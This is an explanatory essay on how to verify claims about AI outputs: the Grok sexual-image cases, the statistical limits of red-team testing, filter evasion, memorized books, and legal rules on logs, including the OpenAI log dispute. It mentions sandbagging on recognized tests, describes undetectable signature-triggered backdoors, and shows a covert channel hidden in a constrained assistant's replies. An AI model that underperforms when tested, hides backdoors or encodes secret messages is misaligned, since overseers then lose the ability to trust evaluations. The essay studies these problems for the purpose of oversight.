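| Bouchaud's sample | 30 images of young women or girls | Not required by the definition | Yes |
| The Times's estimate | Not counted | Not required | Yes |
| Internet Watch Foundation | Yes | Topless | According to forum users |
| AI Forensics' conversations | Some suspected | In much of the content, with no figure for minors | Yes |

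None of this establishes what Musk knew on January 14. Bouchaud's report and the Internet Watch Foundation's statement were already public, but Musk may not have read or believed them. Grok's account had apologized on December 28 for sexualized images of two girls. The Guardian's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI generates images of ‘minors in minimal clothing’* (2026) describes a later post from the account that blamed lapses in safeguards. Neither post mentioned nudity, and a chatbot can apologize for something that never happened, so the posts are weak evidence on their own. An internal report that Musk had received would be much stronger evidence.

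The statement that Grok refuses illegal requests looks weaker. In July, xAI sued a South Carolina user, alleging that he had made child sexual abuse material with Grok. If the allegation is true, Grok did produce something illegal. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the company's claim that the man designed prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards, which would fit Musk's exception for hacking. But AI Forensics found that users of Grok on X hadn't needed to get around safeguards, because simple requests worked. Bouchaud documented Grok complying with a sexually explicit request to alter a teenager's picture.

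### What courts and regulators have found

A Dutch court examined a related claim when Offlimits, a Dutch center of expertise on online sexual abuse, asked it to stop Grok from undressing people in images without their consent. At a hearing on March 12, xAI's lawyers argued that strict safeguards had been in place since January 20. According to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch court orders X Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content* (2026), the court had to decide whether the companies had made such images impossible, as they claimed, or whether reasonable doubt remained. It found that the companies had not made them impossible, and issued a preliminary injunction on March 26.

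IO+'s *Dutch court bans Grok AI from making non consensual nudes* reports that Offlimits demonstrated in court that Grok could create nude images of children and turn photographs of clothed people into topless images. Such a demonstration refutes a claim that Grok cannot make these images, but it doesn't show what Grok had made for other users before January 14. The judgment is also interim, not a final finding.

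Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on October 14, states that the case now focuses on X's duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom had not yet decided whether there were reasonable grounds to believe X had broken the law. The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved on December 3, according to Vergnolle.

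Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on November 23, alleging that the companies' design choices led to a proliferation of child sexual abuse material (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXSI, replied that such material "has no place on X or in Grok" and that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Three teenagers in Tennessee have also sued (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*), and all of these claims are still allegations.

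### What outsiders can sample

The outside studies were possible because Grok posted its pictures publicly, which most chatbots don't do. Even so, Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch. Musk also sued CCDH in 2023 over an earlier study that used data from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

Public samples also become less complete as people delete posts. By January 15, 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X. If CCDH had collected its sample that day, it might have found about 29 such images instead of 101, and its estimate would have been far too low.

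Outsiders can also send their own requests. Ofcom announced in its *Transparency notice* (2026) that its researchers would use accounts it controlled to study X and Grok in February and March. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Grok still made sexualized images on request, even when users said the people shown hadn't consented. Such tests can refute a claim that a service always refuses, but because the testers choose the prompts, they can't measure how often ordinary users get such images.

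Even if testers used typical prompts, they could rarely send enough of them. If 3,000 requests produced no illegal images, the upper limit on the rate would be 1 in 1,000. A service with 1 billion outputs a day could still produce a million illegal images a day within that limit. Testers would have to send 20 million requests to match the audit of 20 million logs.

Only the provider, or someone with access to its records, can draw a random sample of private outputs. Grok's private outputs probably matter most. Conger and colleagues report that X's January restrictions did not apply to Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private. AI Forensics describes images from xAI's separate image tool as far more explicit than those on X.

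A regulator could order a company to keep its records and then sample them itself. On January 8, the European Commission extended an order requiring X to preserve its data about Grok until the end of 2026. But according to AI Forensics, the law that the Commission was enforcing did not cover Grok's own website and apps at the time. Ofcom determined in February that xAI was also outside the scope of its investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Both regulators may therefore be able to sample what Grok posted on X but not what it made in private.

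## Claims that a model cannot produce something

A random sample shows how often a service gave its users a certain kind of output. A claim that a model cannot produce something also covers prompts that nobody has sent yet, so even a complete log with no violations can't establish it. Suppose the hypothetical provider says its chatbot "cannot" write instructions for making a nerve agent. If the claim is about the model alone, it is almost certainly false in the strict sense. Software around the model can provide some guarantees, but they are narrower than "cannot" suggests.

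### Every text has some probability

A token's probability is proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the sampling temperature. This value is always greater than zero, so every token has some chance. At T = 1, a token that scores 30 points below the top-scoring token has a probability of at most about 1 in 10 trillion.

If the tokens in a 100-token text have a geometric mean probability of 0.01, the probability of the whole text is 10⁻²⁰⁰. A service that generates a billion outputs a day would almost certainly never produce that text by chance, even if it ran for the age of the universe.

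However, that number applies to only one prompt. If the prompt asks the model to repeat the text, each token might have a probability of 0.999, which gives the whole text a probability of about 90 percent. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compares such a prompt to pasting a text into a word processor. A sensible capability claim therefore excludes content that the user supplied. That still leaves many prompts that supply only part of the content, such as the first half of a recipe.

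Some services give certain tokens a probability of exactly zero. In top-k sampling, the software keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100 percent. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and k is 2, their probabilities are 73, 27 and 0 percent.

A text that contains an excluded token is impossible after that prompt but may be possible after others, because the top k tokens change with the prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so nobody can check them all. A request to repeat the text would probably put all its tokens in the top k.

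### Blocking outputs in software

Constrained decoding limits a model's output to strings that fit a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. Before choosing each token, the software identifies which tokens could continue a valid string and sets the probability of all others to zero.

Suppose a clinic's booking assistant can reply only with one of 365 dates and one of 20 times. An auditor could list all 7,300 possible replies and confirm that none is a recipe for a nerve agent. The claim that the assistant cannot produce such a recipe is the strongest kind of capability claim a developer can make because, if the software works, it is true for every prompt and seed, and would remain true if somebody replaced the model.

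The guarantee is much weaker if the grammar allows free text. Requiring every reply to be valid JSON doesn't prevent a dangerous recipe from appearing inside a field. A grammar can exclude particular words, but it can't recognize every description of a chemical process. If the model and the user shared a code, even the booking assistant could theoretically send a secret message. Each choice among 7,300 replies carries almost 13 bits, so about 1,250 replies could encode 2,000 bytes of instructions.

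A chatbot needs to produce free text, so its developer might instead block a list of forbidden passages. The software checks whether the next token would complete a forbidden run of words and, if so, chooses another token. In 2022 Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that stopped a model from reproducing verbatim any long run of words from its training data. They could still extract memorized text in slightly altered form, for example by writing the prompt in capital letters.

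Later measurements show how much an exact filter can miss. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gave Llama 1 13B, an early open model from Meta, the beginning of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The model had a 14.3 percent chance of continuing it exactly. Two slightly different continuations had chances of 14.8 and 6.7 percent, and a filter that blocked only the exact passage would have missed both. For some other passages, the chance of an exact copy was zero but the chance of a near copy was over 85 percent.

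Listing the near copies isn't practical either. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion strings differ from a 50-token passage in at most two places. The software could measure how similar an output is to each forbidden passage, but somebody would have to choose a cutoff, and the guarantee would rule out only outputs that score above it.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas and colleagues proposed a guarantee that comes from how a developer builds the model. It compares the model with a "safe" model that never had access to a particular copyrighted work, C. A model is k-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt x and every output y,

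p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x).

Here p is the probability that the model outputs y, and safe_C is the probability that the safe model does. If k is 10, the model is at most 1,024 times as likely as the safe model to copy the work. If the safe model's chance of copying it is 10⁻²⁰⁰, the model's chance is at most about 10⁻¹⁹⁷.

One way to build such a model is to split the training data in two, with each copyrighted work in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model takes the lower of the two models' probabilities for each output, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. This example is adapted from one by Vyas and colleagues:

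| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lower of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted work A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Copyrighted work B | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary text 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Ordinary text 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Each model copies a work half the time, but the combined model never does. It is at most twice as likely as either model to produce any given output, so k is 1.

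The guarantee is relative to the safe model, so it rules out little when that model would also give the output. For example, both models would repeat a text on request. The method also depends on keeping each work in only one half of the data, which is difficult when websites quote the same passages. It would do little to prevent a model from giving instructions for making a nerve agent, because both halves could contain the relevant chemistry in different words.

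*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that near access-free models can still copy their training data word for word. One problem is that the limit, k, applies to each prompt separately. If k is 1, a model can reveal one bit of a hidden text per answer and still satisfy the definition, so a user could reconstruct a 2,000-byte text with 16,000 prompts.

The other problem is that k can be very large for some prompts. Suppose Model 1 always returns a certain poem when prompted with its theme. Model 2 has never seen the poem and gives it a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. The poem is the only output that both models could give, so rescaling raises its probability to 100 percent. The combined model still satisfies the formula, but only with k at about 664, which allows it to return the poem every time. Vyas and colleagues also describe a method that rejects outputs above a fixed limit and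 tries again, but Cohen found that it might never finish in a case like this.

Cohen argues that no developer can promise a model will never reproduce a copyrighted work, since a malicious user can always make it do so. The proposed alternative protects users who would be unlikely to copy a work if the model had never had access to it. Let β be that small chance. Cohen proves that differentially private training, which limits how much any one document can affect the model, keeps the real chance of copying to at most about

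e^ε × β × N,

where ε measures how strict the training is and N is the number of copyrighted works in the data. The data must contain no more than one item derived from each work. If ε is 5, N is 200,000 and β is one in a billion, the limit is about 3 percent. That isn't very reassuring, and Cohen calls the result mostly theoretical.

### What failed attempts show

To support a claim that a model cannot produce a forbidden output, developers usually have testers send prompts designed to elicit it and report how often they succeed. A single success refutes the claim, but failures are much harder to interpret.

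Trying each prompt once can badly understate what a model might do. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, with no tricks to get around their safety training. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the highest-scoring token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

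Another model judged the answers, and its mistakes add up over so many samples. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer even if none did. The much lower result for Olmo suggests that the judge made such mistakes less often than that, but some of the 74 percent may still be false alarms.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test without failures should change an investigator's mind. Suppose a model either gives harmful answers at a rate p or at half that rate. After n harmless answers, the odds in favor of the higher rate are multiplied by

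[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

The table applies this to a test with 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set called AdvBench. The last column uses the same method to compare p with a rate of zero. In both cases, the investigator starts at 50 percent.

| Higher rate, p | Chance that the rate is p rather than p/2 | Chance that the rate is p rather than zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 37% |
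| 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 49% |

The test is informative about common failures but nearly useless for rare ones. Its results also depend on the test prompts resembling the ones that matter. Kaur concludes that a clean test of this kind, however large, provides almost no evidence about whether *any* prompt could elicit the instructions.

Failure by skilled testers can be stronger evidence, because it is surprising if the model has the capability. Suppose they would succeed 90 percent of the time against a dangerous model and 10 percent of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. But if they would succeed against the acceptable model 85 percent of the time, failure reduces the odds by only a third.

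These success rates are usually unknown. A developer could estimate them by giving the testers some models it knows have the capability, without saying which. The estimate might still not predict how well future users will do, since they will have more time and may discover new techniques. Kaur also notes that some models can deliberately do worse on tests they recognize.

### Undetectable backdoors

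A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when an input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how someone who trains a classifier for a customer could add a backdoor that the customer can't find by testing.

The method uses a digital signature, a code that software can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The altered classifier behaves exactly like the original unless the input contains a valid signature. Without the key, a tester has practically no chance of finding an input on which the two behave differently. Somebody could do the same to a chatbot by altering the software around it. The chatbot could refuse every request for nerve-agent instructions during months of testing, then answer one that included a valid signature.

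An inspector who could read that software might notice the signature check. But the researchers also proved that, for one family of classifiers, they could hide a backdoor from someone who had the complete model and its training data by tampering with the random numbers used in training. That result doesn't cover today's large language models, though it shows that access to a model's weights doesn't always make testing conclusive.

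The provider may not know about a backdoor, for example if a contractor trained part of its system. It would then be making a false claim in good faith.

### Estimating rare outputs

If no backdoor is hiding the behavior, researchers can sometimes estimate how rare an output is without waiting for it to occur. In importance sampling, they deliberately make the output more common, then correct the estimate for that change.

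Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, which occurs in one prompt in a million. A tester creates a set of prompts in which one in ten contains the phrase, making it 100,000 times as common. If 2 percent of all the prompts in the set produce the dangerous answer, the tester divides by 100,000 and estimates that two in 10 million ordinary prompts would produce it.

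Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using very small models with one to four layers. They studied single tokens that the models chose at rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000 random prompts. They established the true rates with about 4.3 billion samples, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model to estimate them. Ordinary sampling would nearly always have found nothing and estimated zero. Importance sampling was generally the most accurate method.

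Some methods for estimating how often a model produces a rare output require finding prompts that trigger it. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this search often failed for the rarest tokens, giving an estimate of zero. A developer could easily mistake an estimate of zero for evidence that the model can't produce the token.

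Parulekar and Liu instead divide the problem into steps, working with the model's internal values rather than its prompts. If one case in ten passes the first step, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on for six steps, the overall rate is one in a million. Their method was often more accurate than the best earlier alternative, which tended to overestimate the probability of the rarest events. For a safety claim, however, it may be better to overestimate than to underestimate. The experiments used models with no more than four layers.

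Other methods work on full-sized models but measure slightly different things. Angell and colleagues adjusted a model's internal values to make harmful answers more likely, then corrected for the change. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 for a particular request. They also found that innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one request is a poor guide to similar ones.

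In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues studied how risk grows with the number of requests. They measured each test request's probability of producing a harmful answer, fitted a curve to the ten highest values, and extended it to a larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

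The hypothetical provider would need to extend the curve much further than Jones and colleagues did. They tested increases of up to about a thousandfold, while March's 31 billion outputs are about 34 million times as many as 900. They also assumed that users' requests came from the same distribution as the test requests. A new technique for evading the safety training would suddenly make that assumption false.

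Outsiders can make some estimates without access to a model's weights. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 using only the models' answers. They used another model to define a distribution of artificial prompts, then searched in steps for increasingly extreme behavior, with as few as 200 requests. For these two models, they measured excessively long answers, not dangerous ones. They warn that the results depend on the chosen distribution and don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

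A developer can use methods like these to support a claim such as "less than once in 10 million prompts of this kind". The developer has to specify the distribution of prompts, because the same model could produce the output at a very different rate on another distribution.

### Testing open models for memorized books

Anyone with a model's weights can use a likelihood test to calculate the probability that the model will produce a particular forbidden text after a given prompt. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) did this for 200 books and 14 open models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*.

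The researchers divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens. For each passage, they calculated the chance that the model, prompted with the first 50 tokens, would reproduce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorized if this chance was at least 0.1 percent. This threshold is hard to meet, because even if the model gave each of the 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, the chance of producing all of them would be only about 0.5 percent.

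Most models had memorized little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Passages with at least a 1 percent chance of exact reproduction covered 91 percent of the book, and those with at least a 50 percent chance covered 43 percent. Less than 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, met the 1 percent threshold.

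Across a large collection of books, the model had memorized only about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen passages, an average that hid this difference. A developer could truthfully say that the model rarely reproduced its training data and still be wrong to say that it couldn't reproduce *Harry Potter*. Starting with only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the researchers generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They used a method that searches for highly probable text and supplied the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter.

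Low probabilities are less conclusive because a different prompt can raise them. The researchers could extract about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from the same model with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. A developer who had tested only short prompts would have badly underestimated how much the model had memorized.

For a book published after the model was trained, longer prompts made no such difference. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no 50-token continuation had as much as a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being generated. This is good evidence that the model would almost never reproduce that book from prompts of this kind. Ordinary sampling could not have established such a low rate.

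If the provider of a closed model doesn't reveal these probabilities, someone who can only buy the model's answers has to estimate them by sampling. According to calculations in a 2026 paper on near copies, reliably estimating a probability of 0.1 percent takes about 100,000 samples. Publishing the weights therefore makes a capability claim much easier for outsiders to check, even though it makes past outputs impossible to trace.

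### Linking a test to the deployed model

A test result is useful only if it applies to the model that people use. A provider could send a cautious version to testers and serve a different one to the public. With a closed model, outsiders can't compare the two versions' files.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the test inside an enclave. The provider loads the model, and the auditor loads the questions and the scoring program. Neither side has to reveal its secrets, so the auditor can't copy the weights and the provider can't train the model on the questions. The enclave runs the test and signs the result, which goes into a public registry. A user's software can later check that it is connected to the tested model. The researchers built a prototype with Llama 3.1.

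In 2024 South and colleagues proposed a cryptographic alternative. The provider commits to its model's weights and produces zero-knowledge proofs that the model gave certain answers to a set of test questions, so anyone can verify the score. Later proofs of individual answers can show that the service is using the same model.

Both methods need to cover more than the weights, because the same model may behave differently if the provider changes its hidden instructions, safety filter or sampling rule after the test. The provider could also repeat the test and publish only the best result, unless the registry records each test before it begins. A verified score also has the same statistical limits as an unverified one.

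### Testing for illegal images

Claims that a model cannot produce child sexual abuse imagery are unusually difficult to test, because a tester who gets the model to produce an image may be committing a crime, even if the purpose is to make the model safer. In Britain, for example, it is illegal to make an indecent image of a child, and this can include generating one with AI.

Testers can work around part of this problem by testing only the filter that screens requests and stopping before the model draws anything. This can reveal a faulty filter, but not whether the image model would have produced an illegal picture or whether a later filter would have caught it. Testers can also check whether the model can draw children in ordinary scenes and, separately, naked adults. A model that can do both may be able to combine them, but this is only indirect evidence.

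Authorized testing is meant to remove this obstacle. In November 2025, the British government announced a plan that would let it permit chosen AI developers and child-protection organizations to try to generate such images under controlled conditions. They could test the whole system, including whether small changes to a prompt get past its filters, and the developer could fix any weaknesses before release.

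The testers would need to keep enough evidence for others to rely on their results without keeping more illegal images than necessary. For each attempt, they could record the prompt, seed, model version and filter results, along with a hash of any illegal image. Another authorized tester could then repeat the attempt and, if the software is deterministic, should get an image with the same hash.

Even if authorized testers fail to produce any illegal images, their test only bounds how often the model would produce them in response to similar requests. People who deliberately seek such images may use very different requests. They can also fine-tune an open model on illegal images after the test, producing a model that no authorized tester has examined.

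## What courts and regulators require

A court has to rule for one side even when the records are missing, whereas an auditor who follows Zhao's rule can call a claim undecidable. The court relies on the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

Suppose somebody sues the hypothetical provider over an answer the provider says its chatbot never gave. In an ordinary US civil case, the plaintiff must show that the chatbot more likely than not gave it. The failed search described earlier left a 19 percent chance that a screenshot was genuine. If the court accepted that figure, the provider would win, although an auditor would call its item claim undecidable.

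### Missing entries as evidence

US courts generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Rule 803 of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for business records, and Rule 803(7) extends it to entries that are missing from them. *Absence Of Business Records*, a chapter of a treatise on evidence, gives the example of a prosecution for stealing a rental car, in which an employee can testify that a search of the company's computer found no rental at the time. The rule's drafters considered the lack of an entry that would ordinarily exist "satisfactory evidence" that the event didn't happen.

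Under the U.S. Code (2011), a party can offer a missing entry to prove that something did not happen if the business regularly kept records of that kind of event. Someone with knowledge of the events must have made those records, or supplied the information for them, at about the time the events occurred. A custodian or another qualified witness must confirm this. There must also be no sign that the records are untrustworthy, and since 2014 the opposing side has had to show any such sign.

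A provider that logs every answer could probably meet these conditions for its ordinary customers, but not for customers with zero data retention, because it doesn't regularly keep records of their answers. The UNC School of Government's *Absence of Records* explains that North Carolina's version of the rule covers only matters that a business regularly recorded "and preserved", so a provider that deletes chats after 30 days would struggle to rely on a search it ran on day 60. The other side could also point to known faults in the logging software, such as SWE-agent's failure to record rejected replies.

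Evidence that meets the conditions is admitted, but the jury can still give it little weight. Many courts don't treat automatic logs as hearsay, because no person made the statement. The party offering the log then has to show that the system that produced it works reliably.

### Penalties for lost records

A company can usually delete chats on schedule without breaking a rule of evidence, until it should expect a lawsuit in which they matter. If it then fails to take reasonable steps to keep the chats, and nobody can restore or replace them, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as barring the company from using related evidence.

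The judge can go further only after finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of the records. The judge may then presume that the records were unfavorable to the company, tell the jury to presume so, or even end the case.

Rule 37(b) lets a judge treat a disputed fact as established when a party disobeys a court order. If a provider defied an order to keep its logs, the court could therefore treat its denial that the model produced an output as false, even though nobody can check the denial any longer.

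### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other news organizations later joined. The parties dispute, among other things, how often ChatGPT reproduces those articles for its users. OpenAI called such reproduction "a rare bug" in January 2024. Checking whether it is rare requires examining a large number of ChatGPT's outputs.

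In January 2025, the news organizations asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting chat logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order the company to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without an order. On May 13, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

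OpenAI asked District Judge Sidney Stein to reconsider the order, and Stein refused in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some people would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyrights. If so, the surviving chats would make copying look rarer than it was.

The two sides later agreed that OpenAI could stop keeping newly deleted chats as of September 26, 2025. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) requires OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside. That requirement does not cover data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). OpenAI must also keep saving the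 outputs of accounts both sides have agreed on.

#### Twenty million chats

The parties also argued over how many chats the news organizations could examine. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. The plaintiffs later asked for 120 million and accepted 20 million as a first step. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), OpenAI drew these at random from chats dated December 2022 to November 2024. It left out business and API customers, so the sample can't support a claim about everything OpenAI's models produced in those two years.

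OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample. It offered to search the chats itself and produce only those involving the plaintiffs' work, but Wang rejected the offer, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Under that proposal, the plaintiffs would have received only the chats that OpenAI's search found, with no way to check how many it had missed.

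OpenAI argued that the chats belonged to people uninvolved in the lawsuit. It said it had removed or masked identifying details, but still called the demand an invasion of privacy. In a letter to Wang, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called this concern "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence. OpenAI (2025) also objected to a separate order to give the same chats to the authors suing it.

Stein upheld Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes Stein's finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats. Stein also found the privacy interest weaker than in an earlier case involving secretly recorded phone calls, because users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. That is a good distinction, but many users probably never expected a newspaper's lawyers to read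 their chats.

#### The request for sanctions

The first set of chats OpenAI handed over, in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions, or over 1,000 per chat. Wang called it "unusable", and in January OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions.

In March, Wang ordered the company to produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million chats. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these chats predate OpenAI's filter against reproducing books and news articles. They are better evidence of what the model did without the filter than later chats would be. Wang also found that OpenAI's designated witness was "not sufficiently or properly prepared", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

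On July 9, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it compressed tens of billions of chats so that nobody could search them, deleted billions more, destroyed nearly all its API logs and kept deleting after the May 2025 order. They also say OpenAI searched its API logs for the Times's examples soon after the lawsuit began, but later told the court it had no tool for such searches. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes a lawyer for the Daily News who accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence". Much of the testimony supporting the motion is blacked out in the public filing.

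OpenAI denies obstructing the case. It replied in August that the plaintiffs wanted to "rewrite history" and make an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

The plaintiffs also say the 20 million chats are no longer a fair sample. OpenAI replaced about 1 million chats that it had deleted after the selection, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. In the worst case, if all the missing chats contained copied articles, the true rate of copying was almost 9 percent. A clean random sample of 20 million would have shown that the rate was at most 1.5 in 10 million. The replacements probably had a far smaller effect than the worst case, but nobody can calculate it from the remaining chats.

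The plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, find that the full logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying, and tell the jury that this finding is binding. That would settle the question without anyone counting the copies, and OpenAI is right that it would spare the plaintiffs from proving part of their case. But without such sanctions, a company could gain by destroying records that would have hurt it.

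As of November 2, the court hearing the New York Times's case against OpenAI had not decided whether to rule for either side without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI says the court dismissed some of the Times's claims in August.

### Europe's presumption of a defect

US judges can presume facts against a company as a penalty, but in the European Union a presumption will soon be an ordinary part of cases about harmful products, including software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Member states must apply its rules through their own laws.

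Suppose a man says he took a dangerous dose of medicine because a chatbot recommended it, and the provider denies that the chatbot gave this advice. Under the directive, the case could go as follows:

1. The man presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, such as hospital records and the chat on his phone.
2. The court orders the provider to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
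3. If the provider doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the man's injury is typical of that kind of defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it.
5. The provider can try to rebut both presumptions.

The man still has to prove that he was harmed. The presumption concerns the defect, so it doesn't automatically establish that the chatbot wrote the words on his phone. The provider could rebut the presumption by producing a complete record of his account, ideally with independent evidence that nothing was missing, or by showing that the chatbot was as safe as people were entitled to expect. It wouldn't have to prove that its model had never given such advice to anyone.

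If a provider deleted the chat before any dispute, it may have nothing "at its disposal" to disclose, and the presumption for failing to disclose might not apply. The man could then rely on another provision, which helps people who face excessive difficulty proving their case, for example because the product is technically complex. He would have to show that a defect, or its link to his injury, was likely. A customer who can't inspect the weights or the logs has a good argument that the difficulty is excessive, but a screenshot alone might not show that a defect was likely.

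The directive covers only certain kinds of harm to people, including death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. A politician whose reputation is damaged by a false answer couldn't sue under it. People can sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and the company responsible, and the right to sue normally expires after ten years. A provider that deletes its logs after six months may therefore have no records to use in its defense.

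### Duties to log, mark and prevent

Laws written specifically for AI mostly require companies to keep records or take precautions. None of those described here requires a developer to prove that no copy of its model ever produced a particular output.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events. As Zhao points out, it doesn't specify which records would settle a claim. It also doesn't require a company to store the full text of every answer. Providers and the organizations that use the systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the recording requirement until December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in Annex I products, such as toys and elevators. A general chatbot isn't covered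 unless somebody uses it for one of these purposes.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to ensure that synthetic text, images, audio and video carry a machine-readable mark and that software can detect them as AI-generated. The marking method must be effective and robust only as far as technically feasible. The duty began on August 2, 2026, and systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. An accompanying voluntary code of practice calls for both signed metadata and hidden watermarks. A mark that identifies a picture only as AI-generated meets the basic duty but doesn't help a provider show that the picture came from somebody else's model.

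The 2026 regulation also added a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems that providers intend for this purpose and systems that lack reasonable safety measures to prevent it. Providers had until December 2, 2026, to comply. A single illegal image wouldn't by itself show that a general image generator lacked reasonable measures. Violating the AI Act's bans can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

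California's SB 942, as amended in 2025, comes closest to addressing the item claim directly. Since August 2026, it has required providers with more than 1 million monthly users to offer a free tool that lets people assess whether the provider's own system created or altered an image, video or audio file. The tool doesn't have to cover text, so the nerve-agent screenshot falls outside the law unless someone claims the picture itself is AI-generated. Where feasible and reasonable, providers must also hide a disclosure in the file that includes the company's name, the system's version, the time and a unique identifier. The identifier could help a provider find the matching log entry, but the law doesn't treat the tool's failure to find a disclosure as proof that the file came from elsewhere.

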